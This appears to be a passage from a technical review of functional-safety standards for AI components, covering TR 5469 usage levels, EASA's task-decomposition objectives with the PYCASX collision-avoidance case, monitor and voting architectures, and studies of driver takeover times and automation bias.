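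The trouble is that TR 5469's own example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The forecaster's main purpose is to lower that rate by prompting operators to act before the shutdown has to. A misleading forecast could equally raise it. If the shutdown is the last protection, then

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the shutdown fails on demand

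Suppose gas reaches the flammability limit once every two years when operators are alert, and the shutdown fails once in 200 demands. An accident would then happen about once in 400 years. If operators come to trust reassuring forecasts and act late, so that gas reaches the limit every year, an accident would happen about once in 200 years, which doubles the risk even though the shutdown is as reliable as before.

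Operators can also trigger the shutdown by hand from the control room, and a low forecast may lead them to wait. Their right to override the advice is of limited use, because they can't check a prediction for a spot with no sensor and may have only minutes to decide. The forecaster also receives copies of the shutdown's sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could both mislead the operators and delay the automatic shutdown. The AI wouldn't have caused that fault, but the forecast would add less protection than it seems to.

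The forecaster could arguably even be classified as A2. Flehmig and colleagues describe it as part of the safety-related system but outside its safety function. The definition of A2 covers AI in a safety-related system that can't make automated decisions and, read literally, includes the forecaster.

Level C seems the better choice for the current design. Level D would be easier to defend if engineers set the shutdown's integrity level using a demand rate that allows for misleading forecasts, and if the rules for manual shutdown didn't depend on the forecast. Both changes are feasible. Without them, the claim that the AI has no effect on the safety function depends on the untested assumption that operators will ignore the AI when it is wrong.

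At level C, the developers would have to assign the models a class. The dispersion model could plausibly be in class II, since it has only 12 terms, which engineers can inspect before use. The seven neural networks are harder to inspect and are the source of the underestimates.

The developers would also have to stop updating the models in service, but this would be a smaller loss than it seems. Flehmig and colleagues hope to build up "proven-in-use" evidence, which for conventional software requires documented conditions of use, a record of failures, and an analysis of how future use will differ from past use. A fixed model would suit this plan better, because every update would change the product that the record covers.

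### Grading the difficulty of the task

TR 5469's table distinguishes between easy and difficult tasks only where difficulty changes the class. *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a level called AI-SIL that depends partly on the task's difficulty. Engineers first divide the function into conventional and AI-based components. They then rate the complexity of the AI component's inputs (called entropy) and outputs (called non-determinism). They combine these ratings with the function's existing SIL to get the AI-SIL, which indicates how rigorous the development has to be.

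Suppose two learned components belong to SIL 2 functions. One reads a pressure and a temperature and decides whether to stop a pump. The other reads camera images and steers a vehicle around people in a warehouse. Both are at usage level A1 and could both be in class II, but the warehouse component would have the higher AI-SIL. This makes sense because tests can feasibly cover a much smaller share of possible camera images than of possible pressures and temperatures.

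The ratings would still need judgement, since nobody can count the scenes a warehouse camera might record. A bigger problem is finding adequate measures for each level. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers tables of recommended measures for each kind of AI at each SIL, like those in IEC 61508 for ordinary software. The measures at a given SIL would have to be as effective for AI as the existing ones are for ordinary software, and the paper concludes that this can hardly be achieved in practice. An AI-SIL has the same problem, because it can rank components by the effort they need, but a high level doesn't guarantee that any known method is good enough. The technology classes address whether adequate methods are known.

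An AI-SIL also could not resolve the dispute over the hydrogen forecaster, because it starts from the SIL of a function that the AI helps to perform, and at level D there is no such function.

### From guidance to requirements

ISO and IEC are turning the guidance into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It began as a single document. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue shows that this project reached its final stage code on 6 May 2024, and Genorma's catalogue lists Part 1 as entering the work programme on the same day. Part 1 contains the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the project, states that developers should use it together with the applicable functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and Part 3 gives examples.

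The specification covers the same three situations as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a development tool. Part 1 also mentions using AI to verify safety functions. BSI describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. It also says that Part 3 will apply to all types of AI, with details on machine learning and some general points on security threats.

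The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 of TS 22440 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian institute's entry for that part. Flehmig and colleagues also cite TS 22440 as a committee draft, and found no existing standard on putting AI into safety-critical systems. The next edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for its extra requirements on class II software, so if that edition comes out first, it will refer developers of that software to requirements that have not yet been published.

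## How is an application broken into basic tasks?

A usage level or an assurance level applies to a particular part of a system, so engineers first have to decide what the parts are and what each one does. The fullest public procedure for this is in EASA's March 2024 guidance. It has six objectives (CO-01 to CO-06) for the applicant, the company seeking approval for its system.

### The six objectives

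The applicant should:

1. list the people who will use the system, with their roles, responsibilities and expected skills (CO-01);
2. identify each user's goals and the high-level tasks that the user and the system accomplish together (CO-02);
3. define what the system is and, where relevant, divide it into subsystems (CO-03);
4. describe how people will use the system, who does which task and what the operating domain is (CO-04);
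5. document how users' views enter the development (CO-05);
6. analyse the system's functions, divide them down to the lowest level, allocate them to parts of the system and mark which of those parts contain a learned model (CO-06).

In EASA's example, the goal is to manage the flight profile, and one high-level task is to descend. The system controls the speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. Each of these smaller tasks has to be discrete and complete. A task may pass from the pilot to the system during the flight, but they can't both have it at once. These requirements limit where engineers can divide the work. If the system moved the throttle while the pilot worked the airbrakes, neither would be in charge of the speed.

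The definition of a system depends on the branch of aviation. On an aircraft, a system is a combination of items arranged to perform a function, and the pilot uses it but is not part of it. In air traffic management, a system also includes procedures and people, such as controllers.

The description in CO-04 is called the concept of operations. In it, the applicant sets out scenarios, each a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event. Some must cover degraded operation, when the system doesn't perform as expected. EASA wants a more formal description than aviation has usually required, because engineers will use it to judge whether the training and test data represent real use. For example, if no scenario includes a night landing in rain, engineers may not notice that the data set doesn't include one either.

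EASA treats CO-04 and CO-06 as separate, linked activities that both start once the applicant has defined the system, although their numbering suggests a sequence. Engineers need to know the functions before they can say who does which task, and a sensible division of those functions depends on knowing how people will use the system. Users' representatives should take part from planning to certification. They may notice, for example, that engineers have separated two tasks that pilots perform as one action.

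Engineers use the list of functions from CO-06 in the functional hazard assessment, where they work out how each function could fail and how bad the effect would be. The list is also the starting point for the requirements on the learned parts.

### From system to item

EASA's breakdown has four layers. A system consists of subsystems, at least one of which contains AI. That subsystem has at least one ML component, which supports one of its functions. The component consists of hardware or software items. At least one item contains a learned model, and the others prepare its input or process its output. In the braking car described earlier, the pedestrian network would be one item and the hand-written rules another.

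Aviation standards already covered the top layer, where ARP4754 deals with developing systems, and the bottom layer, where DO-178C deals with software items and DO-254 with hardware items. EASA added the ML component between them because its new development process for learned models needed an intermediate level. The extra layer makes sense because a network alone only turns numbers into other numbers, so a requirement such as "find the runway" is meaningful only for the network together with the code that scales the image and interprets the result.

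According to mefby's summary, EASA's 2026 draft redefines this layer. The component becomes a flexible container that can hold anything from a small piece of a component to a cluster of them, but looks like an ordinary item from the outside. This would make it easier to fit learned models into existing standards and would give applicants more freedom to choose the boundary that suits them.

SAE and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, have had a joint committee working on an industry standard on the same subject since 2019, and will publish it under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presents the development process meant to form its core. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for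 AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the committee uses a concept similar to EASA's operating domain for the ML component. The standard therefore seems to treat the component as a layer with its own conditions, as EASA does. Werner and colleagues also expect developers to need ARP6983 in addition to ARP4754, which has gaps for systems that contain machine learning.

ED-324 is behind schedule. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. On 27 October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Reports with supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027. The title has also become more modest, from a "process standard" for products implementing AI in the consultation draft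 to "considerations" for systems implemented with machine learning.

### A collision-avoidance system

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied EASA's objectives to PYCASX, an experimental program that warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. The program imitates ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that takes its advice from precalculated tables. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress these tables, which are so large that certified aircraft computers can hardly store them. The networks alone would lose some of the correct advice, so the design adds small lookup tables that restore it.

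The users are pilots, on board or remote, and the high-level task is to avoid a collision when everything else has failed. Both aircraft have to carry ADS-B, a radio system that broadcasts an aircraft's position, speed and altitude. If another aircraft (the intruder) is on a collision course, PYCASX issues an advisory to manoeuvre vertically or horizontally. The pilot first checks that the manoeuvre is safe and then flies it. Werner and colleagues divided the system's work like this:

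| Main function | Sub-functions | Performed by |
|---|---|---|
| Detect other aircraft | Sense the position, height and velocity of both aircraft | GPS and ADS-B |
| Determine whether a collision is imminent | Prepare the data, including the closest point of approach | Conventional software |
| | Calculate and select the best advisory | Neural networks |
| | Resolve conflicts between advisories for several intruders | Conventional software |
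| Inform the pilots | Show and announce the advisory | Display and speaker |

The two ML components are VCAS, which produces vertical advisories, and HCAS, which produces horizontal ones. Under EASA's definitions, each component's network is an item, and the lookup table that corrects it is a conventional item in the same component. Werner and colleagues assume that developers will build everything outside the two components to the ordinary standards.

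This is an easy case, because the original table already contains the right answer for each of its entries, and engineers can compare the network with it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give two reasons for using machine learning in aircraft. It can solve problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility, or it can do a job more efficiently, which is why PYCASX uses it. Nobody has a table of right answers for recognising a runway in fog, so dividing that application's functions in the same way would leave much more to prove. Werner and colleagues suggest a more data-driven application, one with no existing standards, as a harder test.

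The method's developers judged that it fully met 72% of the requirements they took from EASA's objectives and partly met the rest. They scored the requirement for dividing functions as fully met and the one for identifying users as partly met.

### A finer operating domain for the component

EASA requires an operating domain for the system and a more detailed one for each ML component. It calls the detailed version the "operational design domain", a term that road standards use for the whole vehicle.

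To get from one to the other, Werner and colleagues go through the system's conditions and keep those that matter to the component's function. A condition can matter because it limits a physical quantity or because it affects what the data look like. They then convert each condition into terms that the component can perceive. Finally, they add conditions that appear only at this level, such as sensor errors, and have experts review the result. The system's table has 37 entries and the one for VCAS has 16. Some of them show what changes:

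| Condition | System | Vertical component (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Height difference of up to 10,000 feet |
| Latitude and longitude | Any | No entry |
| Flight rules | Visual or instrument | Visual or instrument |
| Vertical speed | Up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down | Same |
| Horizontal airspeed | Up to 600 knots | No entry |
| Weather | Adverse conditions excluded | No entry |
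| Time until aircraft are too close | No entry | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Pilot's reaction time | No entry | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | No entry | None |

Latitude and longitude drop out because a vertical conflict is the same everywhere. Flight rules remain because they affect how pilots fly and therefore which encounters the data should contain. Absolute altitude becomes a height difference, whose limit follows from the other entries. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute and the other descends at the same rate, their height difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. The HCAS limit of 122,000 feet fits the same reasoning, since two aircraft heading towards each other, each at 600 knots, close about that distance (20 nautical miles) in a minute.

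The last two entries are more doubtful. Werner and colleagues set the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier researchers had done, although their own concept of operations has the pilot check the advisory before flying it. In the fastest vertical encounter, a pilot who took five seconds would start the manoeuvre after the height difference had changed by more than 800 feet. The team also set the GPS error to zero, reasoning that only rare events such as solar storms cause large errors at altitude. Deliberate jamming, which airlines now regularly face near war zones, would invalidate this assumption.

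Such entries matter more for a learned component than for ordinary software. EASA's 2026 draft, as mefby describes it, calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace a network's output to a written rule, so they show instead that the output occurred in conditions the system was built for. That argument fails if the declared conditions never occur in a real cockpit.

A table of separate ranges also can't express conditions that depend on each other. PYCASX's table allows any position from 10,000 feet upwards and excludes terrain. Mont Blanc is more than 15,000 feet high, so PYCASX must be switched off near the summit, but readers have to combine the two entries to work this out. EASA expects applicants to define correlated ranges where appropriate, and Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their format can't do this. They suggest a formal modelling language, which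 would also let software check the domain for contradictions.

EASA also wants to know how often each value occurs, since predictions of a model's performance on new data hold only if those data come from the same distribution as the training data. Werner and colleagues filled in this column only for conditions with a single fixed value. The other frequencies can't be filled in until someone collects the data, so the component's domain isn't finished when training begins.

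The HCAS table, with 18 entries, is more complete than the list from MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine learning, which gives six ranges for a comparable horizontal component. MLEAP's list doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so a data set could include helicopters and still comply. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which affects which advisory is best.

### Names for basic tasks

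Werner and colleagues name each function with a verb and a noun, both as general as possible so that the name doesn't imply a particular technology. For example, a network, a table or a person could perform "select advisory". There are also several standard vocabularies, which describe different things.

Roboticists traditionally divide a machine's work into sensing, planning and acting. This division is quick to make and shows where one part depends on another, but it doesn't show how to test each part. Engineers who work on camera and radar systems use narrower terms. Detection determines whether an object is present, classification identifies what kind of object it is, localisation finds where it is, and tracking determines whether it is the same object as in the previous image. These terms are useful for writing requirements because each task has its own kind of error. For example, a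 network could detect every pedestrian but locate them all two metres too far to the left.

ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary standard, defines a task as the action needed to achieve a specific goal, with examples such as classification, regression and ranking. These examples describe the form of a model's output, which helps a test engineer choose a measure of error. The OECD's 2022 framework for classifying AI systems lists seven broader task types for policymakers: recognition, event detection, forecasting, personalisation, interaction support, goal-driven optimisation and reasoning with knowledge structures. In 2024, the US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy of 16 human-AI activities, including monitoring, recommendation and content creation. The taxonomy describes what the AI contributes to a person's goal, regardless of the technique used.

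| Vocabulary | Description of the collision-avoidance system | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Sense, plan, act | GPS and ADS-B sense, the networks plan, the pilot acts | A first division into parts |
| Perception tasks | Hardly apply, because other aircraft broadcast their positions | Requirements for camera and radar components |
| ISO/IEC 22989 examples | Classification, since the output is one of a fixed set of advisories | Choosing test measures for a model |
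| OECD task types | Goal-driven optimisation | Comparing systems across industries |
| NIST activities | Monitoring and recommendation | Describing users' high-level tasks |

The NIST terms suit CO-01 and CO-02, where the applicant describes what users want to achieve, and the perception and ISO terms suit the lowest level of CO-06. A team that takes its requirements from the wrong vocabulary may overlook dangerous errors. For example, engineers who treat the collision-avoidance networks only as classifiers may report that 99% of advisories match the table. But a pilot needs to know what happens in the other 1%, because a slightly weak climb is much less dangerous than a descent into the other aircraft.

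### When to stop dividing

Werner and colleagues keep dividing an application until each function is "atomic", meaning it can't be split further. This rule is hard to apply literally because engineers can split almost any function. For instance, selecting the best advisory could be split into scoring every possible advisory and then picking the one with the best score. EASA asks for division "down to the lowest level" and for as many tasks as necessary, which leaves open much the same question of when to stop.

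A more practical rule is to stop dividing a task once it has its own requirement, a single performer and a way to show that the performer meets the requirement. Under this rule, scoring is worth separating from picking if a network does one and ordinary code does the other, and if someone can define a correct score. Without that definition, the split adds paperwork but no evidence that the requirement is met.

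Engineers usually can't divide the work inside a network, but they can decide how many networks to use. The existing data set for VCAS describes each encounter with four variables. Testing 20 values of each in every combination takes 160,000 cases. MLEAP's horizontal version has six variables, which takes 64 million. A single network for both the vertical and horizontal planes would have nine or ten variables and at least 500 billion combinations, so dividing the job between two networks makes it far easier to test.

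A drawback of this division is that no test of either network covers a combined manoeuvre. A steep turn reduces an aircraft's ability to climb, so a climb and a turn that are each correct in their own plane may be impossible together. The conflict-resolving function in PYCASX handles advisories for several intruders. Engineers would also need a rule for a climb and a turn against the same intruder, which is a separate task created by the division.

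When engineers can't usefully divide a function further, they can divide its operating domain. For example, they can report a pedestrian detector's miss rate for children separately, even though they can't retrain the detector for children alone. For VCAS, they could separate encounters with less than 20 seconds left from the rest. This keeps the learned task whole while revealing weaknesses in parts of the domain that an overall average could mask.

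### Which level to classify

EASA bases a system's AI level on the high-level tasks from CO-02. It warns that dividing the system into "granular lower-level functions" can make the level too high, because some of those functions run without a user watching them.

In PYCASX, the pilot decides whether to follow the advisory and flies the manoeuvre, so the system would probably be at 1B, which covers support for decisions. But the function that selects the advisory, considered by itself, resembles the unsupervised decisions of 3B, because it chooses between climbing and descending automatically and no pilot supervises the choice. The highest level among the functions applies to the whole system, so all of PYCASX would move to 3B, for which the 2024 guidance offers no route to approval. More supervision wouldn't help, because a pilot can't usefully watch a network compare advisories in the last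 minute before a collision.

EASA's warning is sound for the AI level, which describes the user's role. Following it in the safety assessment would be dangerous, because engineers have to examine the selection function by itself to find out what a wrong advisory could do. EASA bases the AI level on high-level tasks and the hazard assessment on the divided functions.

Classifying only the high-level task can also hide risk. Level 1B assumes that the user selects a course of action, but PYCASX gives the pilot one advisory and at most 60 seconds. The pilot can judge whether a descent is safe to fly, but has little chance of judging whether a climb would have been better. The important choice, which manoeuvre to advise, is made in a lower-level function that this approach does not classify.

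The level also depends on where the applicant draws the system's boundary under CO-03, because EASA doesn't count tasks that other systems perform without machine learning. Suppose a manufacturer connects PYCASX to a conventional autopilot that flies the advisories automatically. If the autopilot is part of the AI-based system, the level rises to at least 2A. If the manufacturer calls the autopilot a separate system, the networks still only produce advice, and the manufacturer could argue for 1B even though the pilot no longer has to do anything. EASA's rule that applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt should prevent this if the authority questions the boundary.

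Dividing an application into parts can also make its level too low. In a hypothetical landing aid, one network measures the distance to the runway and another estimates the crosswind. Each only analyses information, so each is at Level 1A. A few lines of ordinary code then turn the results into "continue" or "go around". The pilot now gets decision support that neither network provides alone, but taking the highest level among the learned parts still gives 1A. EASA's new Level 0 for background systems adds to the temptation to divide applications this way, because an applicant who described VCAS and HCAS separately could make their link to the pilot's decision easy to miss.

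A reasonable safeguard is to classify the high-level task, as EASA wants, and then search the list of sub-functions for choices the user never sees. For each one, engineers can ask what the user would notice if the choice were wrong. In PYCASX, a pilot who received the wrong advisory might notice nothing until the other aircraft came into view, so the selection function needs strong evidence even if the whole system is only classified as 1B.

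## Which tasks go to a learned component, to other components or to a person?

Once engineers have divided an application into basic tasks, they have to decide whether to give each one to a learned component, another kind of component or a person. They can ask whether they can specify the task fully, whether its output is easier to check than to produce, how fast the task must be done, how severe an error would be, and whether the system has a safe state to fall back on.

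### Criteria for choosing a performer

If engineers can write down the correct output for every input, ordinary code can usually do the task, and engineers can verify it with established methods. Delseny and colleagues describe machine learning as a way to do tasks that are hard to program step by step, such as finding objects in images. According to Morikawa and Matsubara's *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers who use machine learning can't derive a complete set of tests from the requirements and have to revalidate the whole system after any retraining. The collision-avoidance program PYCASX is an exception, because a table already specifies its advice.

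Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a short route for a robot through a crowded warehouse takes a lot of searching, but a few lines of code can confirm that a proposed route doesn't cross a wall. When a check can be run also matters. On the ground, engineers can compare the PYCASX networks with the full table, but they can hardly do so in flight because the table takes up too much memory.

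Speed, severity and the safe state determine what happens after an error. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from one decision as

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

The middle term is the chance that a wrong output takes effect before anyone or anything stops it. It is high for a fast task with no safe state. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 before staff halted it. The paper calculates that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, but the key number in that calculation, a 15% chance of harm after a failure, is an assumption. The formula also counts only harm from software failures, so it leaves out the harm a person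 can do by overriding a correct output.

Applied to six tasks, the criteria lead to assignments like these:

| Task | Full specification? | Easy to check in use? | Time available | Worst error | Safe state | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate time to collision from radar data | Yes | Yes | Under 0.1 seconds | Death | None that is always safe | Ordinary code |
| Find pedestrians in a camera image | No | No | 0.1 seconds | Death | None that is always safe | ML component with other protection around it |
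| Close hydrogen valves at the flammability limit | Yes | Yes | Seconds | Explosion | Valves closed | Conventional shutdown |
| Plan a robot arm's path | Partly | Yes | About a second | Crushing injury | Arm stopped | ML component within fixed limits |
| Estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue image | No | No | Minutes | Wrong treatment | Wait for a second opinion | Pathologist, with advice from an ML component |
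| Choose an airport after an engine failure | No | Partly | Minutes | Death | None in flight | Pilots, with software that lists options |

Every criterion counts against using a learned component to find pedestrians, but the task goes to one because nothing else can do it ten times a second. For a task like this, the criteria mainly show how much protection the component needs.

### Backup, supervision and voting

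TR 5469 describes three ways to protect a system from its learned component, and engineers can combine them. The principles are the same as for conventional systems, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, but learned components make it harder to define how reliable each part is and how it fails.

In the backup design, a monitor watches the learned component and switches to a conventional controller, or cuts the power, when it detects a problem. The safety requirement applies to the monitor, the switch and the backup together. The backup usually performs worse than the learned component, so false alarms reduce performance. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it triggers the backup every 100 seconds on average. The design fails when the monitor misses an error or detects it too late. Even perfect braking can't stop a car travelling at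 50 km/h within five metres, so engineers have to show that the system can still reach a safe state when the monitor triggers the switch.

A supervisor, also called a safety cage, is a conventional program that keeps a learned component's actions within set limits. The learned component still controls the system within those limits, but the supervisor must meet the safety requirement. Tight limits can remove the benefit of using a learned component, because it ends up behaving much like the supervisor.

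Limits on the output alone are often not enough for something that moves, because it keeps moving after the command changes. Engineers then work out from which states a conventional controller could still keep the system safe. For example, a warehouse vehicle with speed v and braking deceleration a needs at least this much clear distance ahead:

d = v² / 2a

A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs one metre to stop, plus whatever distance it covers before the brakes act. The supervisor leaves steering to the learned planner until the clear distance falls to that total, then brakes. More general versions of this method use barrier functions, which define the edge of the safe region mathematically, though the resulting regions tend to be conservative. This design fails when the supervisor has wrong information about the situation, for instance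 because it gets the distance from the same camera that misled the planner.

Egawa and Mariani reserve voting for cases where engineers know of neither a backup nor suitable limits. Several models do the same task, and a voter compares or combines their outputs. To make shared mistakes less likely, developers can use separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. The requirement applies to the voter and the models together, and the manufacturer pays for developing and running all of them. The vote fails when most of the models make the same mistake, as they might if none of their training data included people carrying umbrellas.

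Morikawa and Matsubara hope to justify voting among learned models by analogy with hardware. ISO 26262 treats a combination of three or more independent hardware faults as safe and requires no measures against it. They think simultaneous errors by three or more models could be treated the same way if the models really work independently. But they know of no accepted way to lower each model's integrity level except the decomposition rules in ISO 26262, so each model might still have to meet the original level, which would make voting much less attractive.

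### Can a simple monitor take over the requirement?

Many engineers would prefer not to have to prove anything about the network. According to Morikawa and Matsubara, developers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety and build it under ordinary quality management if the monitor is sufficiently independent. The monitor then has to meet the SIL or ASIL that the learned component would have had. Before claiming this independence, engineers have to find and remove any cause that could disable both parts and any way a failure in one could spread to the other. In TR 5469's terms, the network would typically move from usage level A1 to C, because its errors would still make the monitor act more often.

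The argument is convincing for the warehouse vehicle, because its supervisor needs only a speed and a distance as inputs and doesn't have to assess whether the planner's route is good.

Monitoring is much weaker for perception. When a network misses a pedestrian, its output breaks no limit and looks exactly like a correct report that no pedestrian is present. To recognise the error, a monitor would have to detect the pedestrian itself, which is the task engineers couldn't specify. The hand-written rules in the simulated braking car reject detections of pedestrians in mid-air, so they catch some false alarms, but they can't catch a missed pedestrian.

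A cruder backup could ignore the camera and brake for every object the car's radar detects. It would miss fewer people, but it would also brake hard for harmless objects, which could kill the driver behind. The same approach works well in a robot cell. A light curtain can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, but stopping the arm for a box loses only a little production. Whether a simple monitor can work therefore depends on how hard the perception is and on whether the system has a harmless safe state.

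Developers can also monitor the input and reject images unlike the training data. Simple limits on each measurement are unlikely to find the gaps in that data, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. For example, the training images might include low sun and wet roads but never both, and separate checks for each condition would accept an image that combines them. The network's confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

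The monitor therefore tends to become another learned model, like the one that checks for unfamiliar images in the braking car. TR 5469 permits this if developers can justify that the monitor is independent enough. Judging whether an image is familiar may be easier than finding every pedestrian in it, but developers must then show that the second model works too, and accepted methods for doing so are just as scarce. In perception, a monitor can take over part of the main network's requirement, but rarely all of it.

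### Fitts's list and Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often give the remaining responsibility to a person. A 1951 American report on air traffic control, led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, compared people and machines in 11 statements. It rated people better at noticing faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and using judgement. It rated machines better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Designers who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

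Part of the list is out of date, because learned models can now perceive patterns and generalise from examples. A more serious flaw is that the rule, taken literally, compares people and machines one function at a time and ignores what kind of job the leftover functions make for a person.

In "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who automate everything they can may leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and little support for them. The operator mostly watches the automation and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires an understanding of the process, but an operator who only watches gets little practice in either. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to monitoring, since unskilled people wouldn't know what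 to look for.

Recent colonoscopy studies differ on whether doctors lose skill after using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the detection rate in a Polish study fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after doctors had been exposed to AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. Among the inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, this final rate was not significantly different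 from the rate before AI.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is within the margin of error, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Colonoscopy is also a weak test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors kept handling the instrument and searching the screen throughout. They got much more practice than a driver who lets the car steer for months.

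### How quickly do drivers take over?

Most measurements of takeover come from automated driving. Researchers usually time a takeover from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles, one of which collected 520 cases from earlier research. The mean takeover times in those cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 75 metres.

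The slowest drivers matter most for safety, and some need far longer than the average of 2.72 seconds to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites research showing that individual times can range from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing urgent is happening. Drivers react faster in urgent situations, but they may also overreact.

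Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more warning time than they need, but get worse if the warning comes much too early. A driver who sees no reason for the warning may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Some cars give drivers hardly any warning that they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. One issued a takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other an average of 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean in the 520 cases, so a driver who waited for the request would probably be too late.

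On real roads, drivers often brake or steer before a Level 2 system switches off. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using these systems and examined 6,206 that didn't involve a planned manoeuvre such as a turn. In 65.6% of the examined takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off.

Danger could still increase after the driver took control. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

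This shows that a safety analysis can't stop at the moment a driver touches the controls. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, since a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect. Many of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, a driver-assistance program, and who may be more practised than most drivers. They were also supposed to be watching the road, unlike Level 3 drivers.

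### How well do people catch bad advice?

A person who checks a machine's advice can be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, or to overlook what it fails to flag, without enough checking.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

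Training people to use AI doesn't prevent its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors with 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

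Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

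The best evidence that people can catch bad advice comes from a mock intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors prescribed two drugs for a mannequin before and after seeing a recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion. But they said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

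The conditions probably explain much of the gap between these doctors and the radiologists. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and each doctor had already chosen a dose. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. An error in a mammogram rating can be much harder to see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. A person is therefore a weak check on the same outputs that a simple monitor can't check.

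People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public in an identification task. The cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

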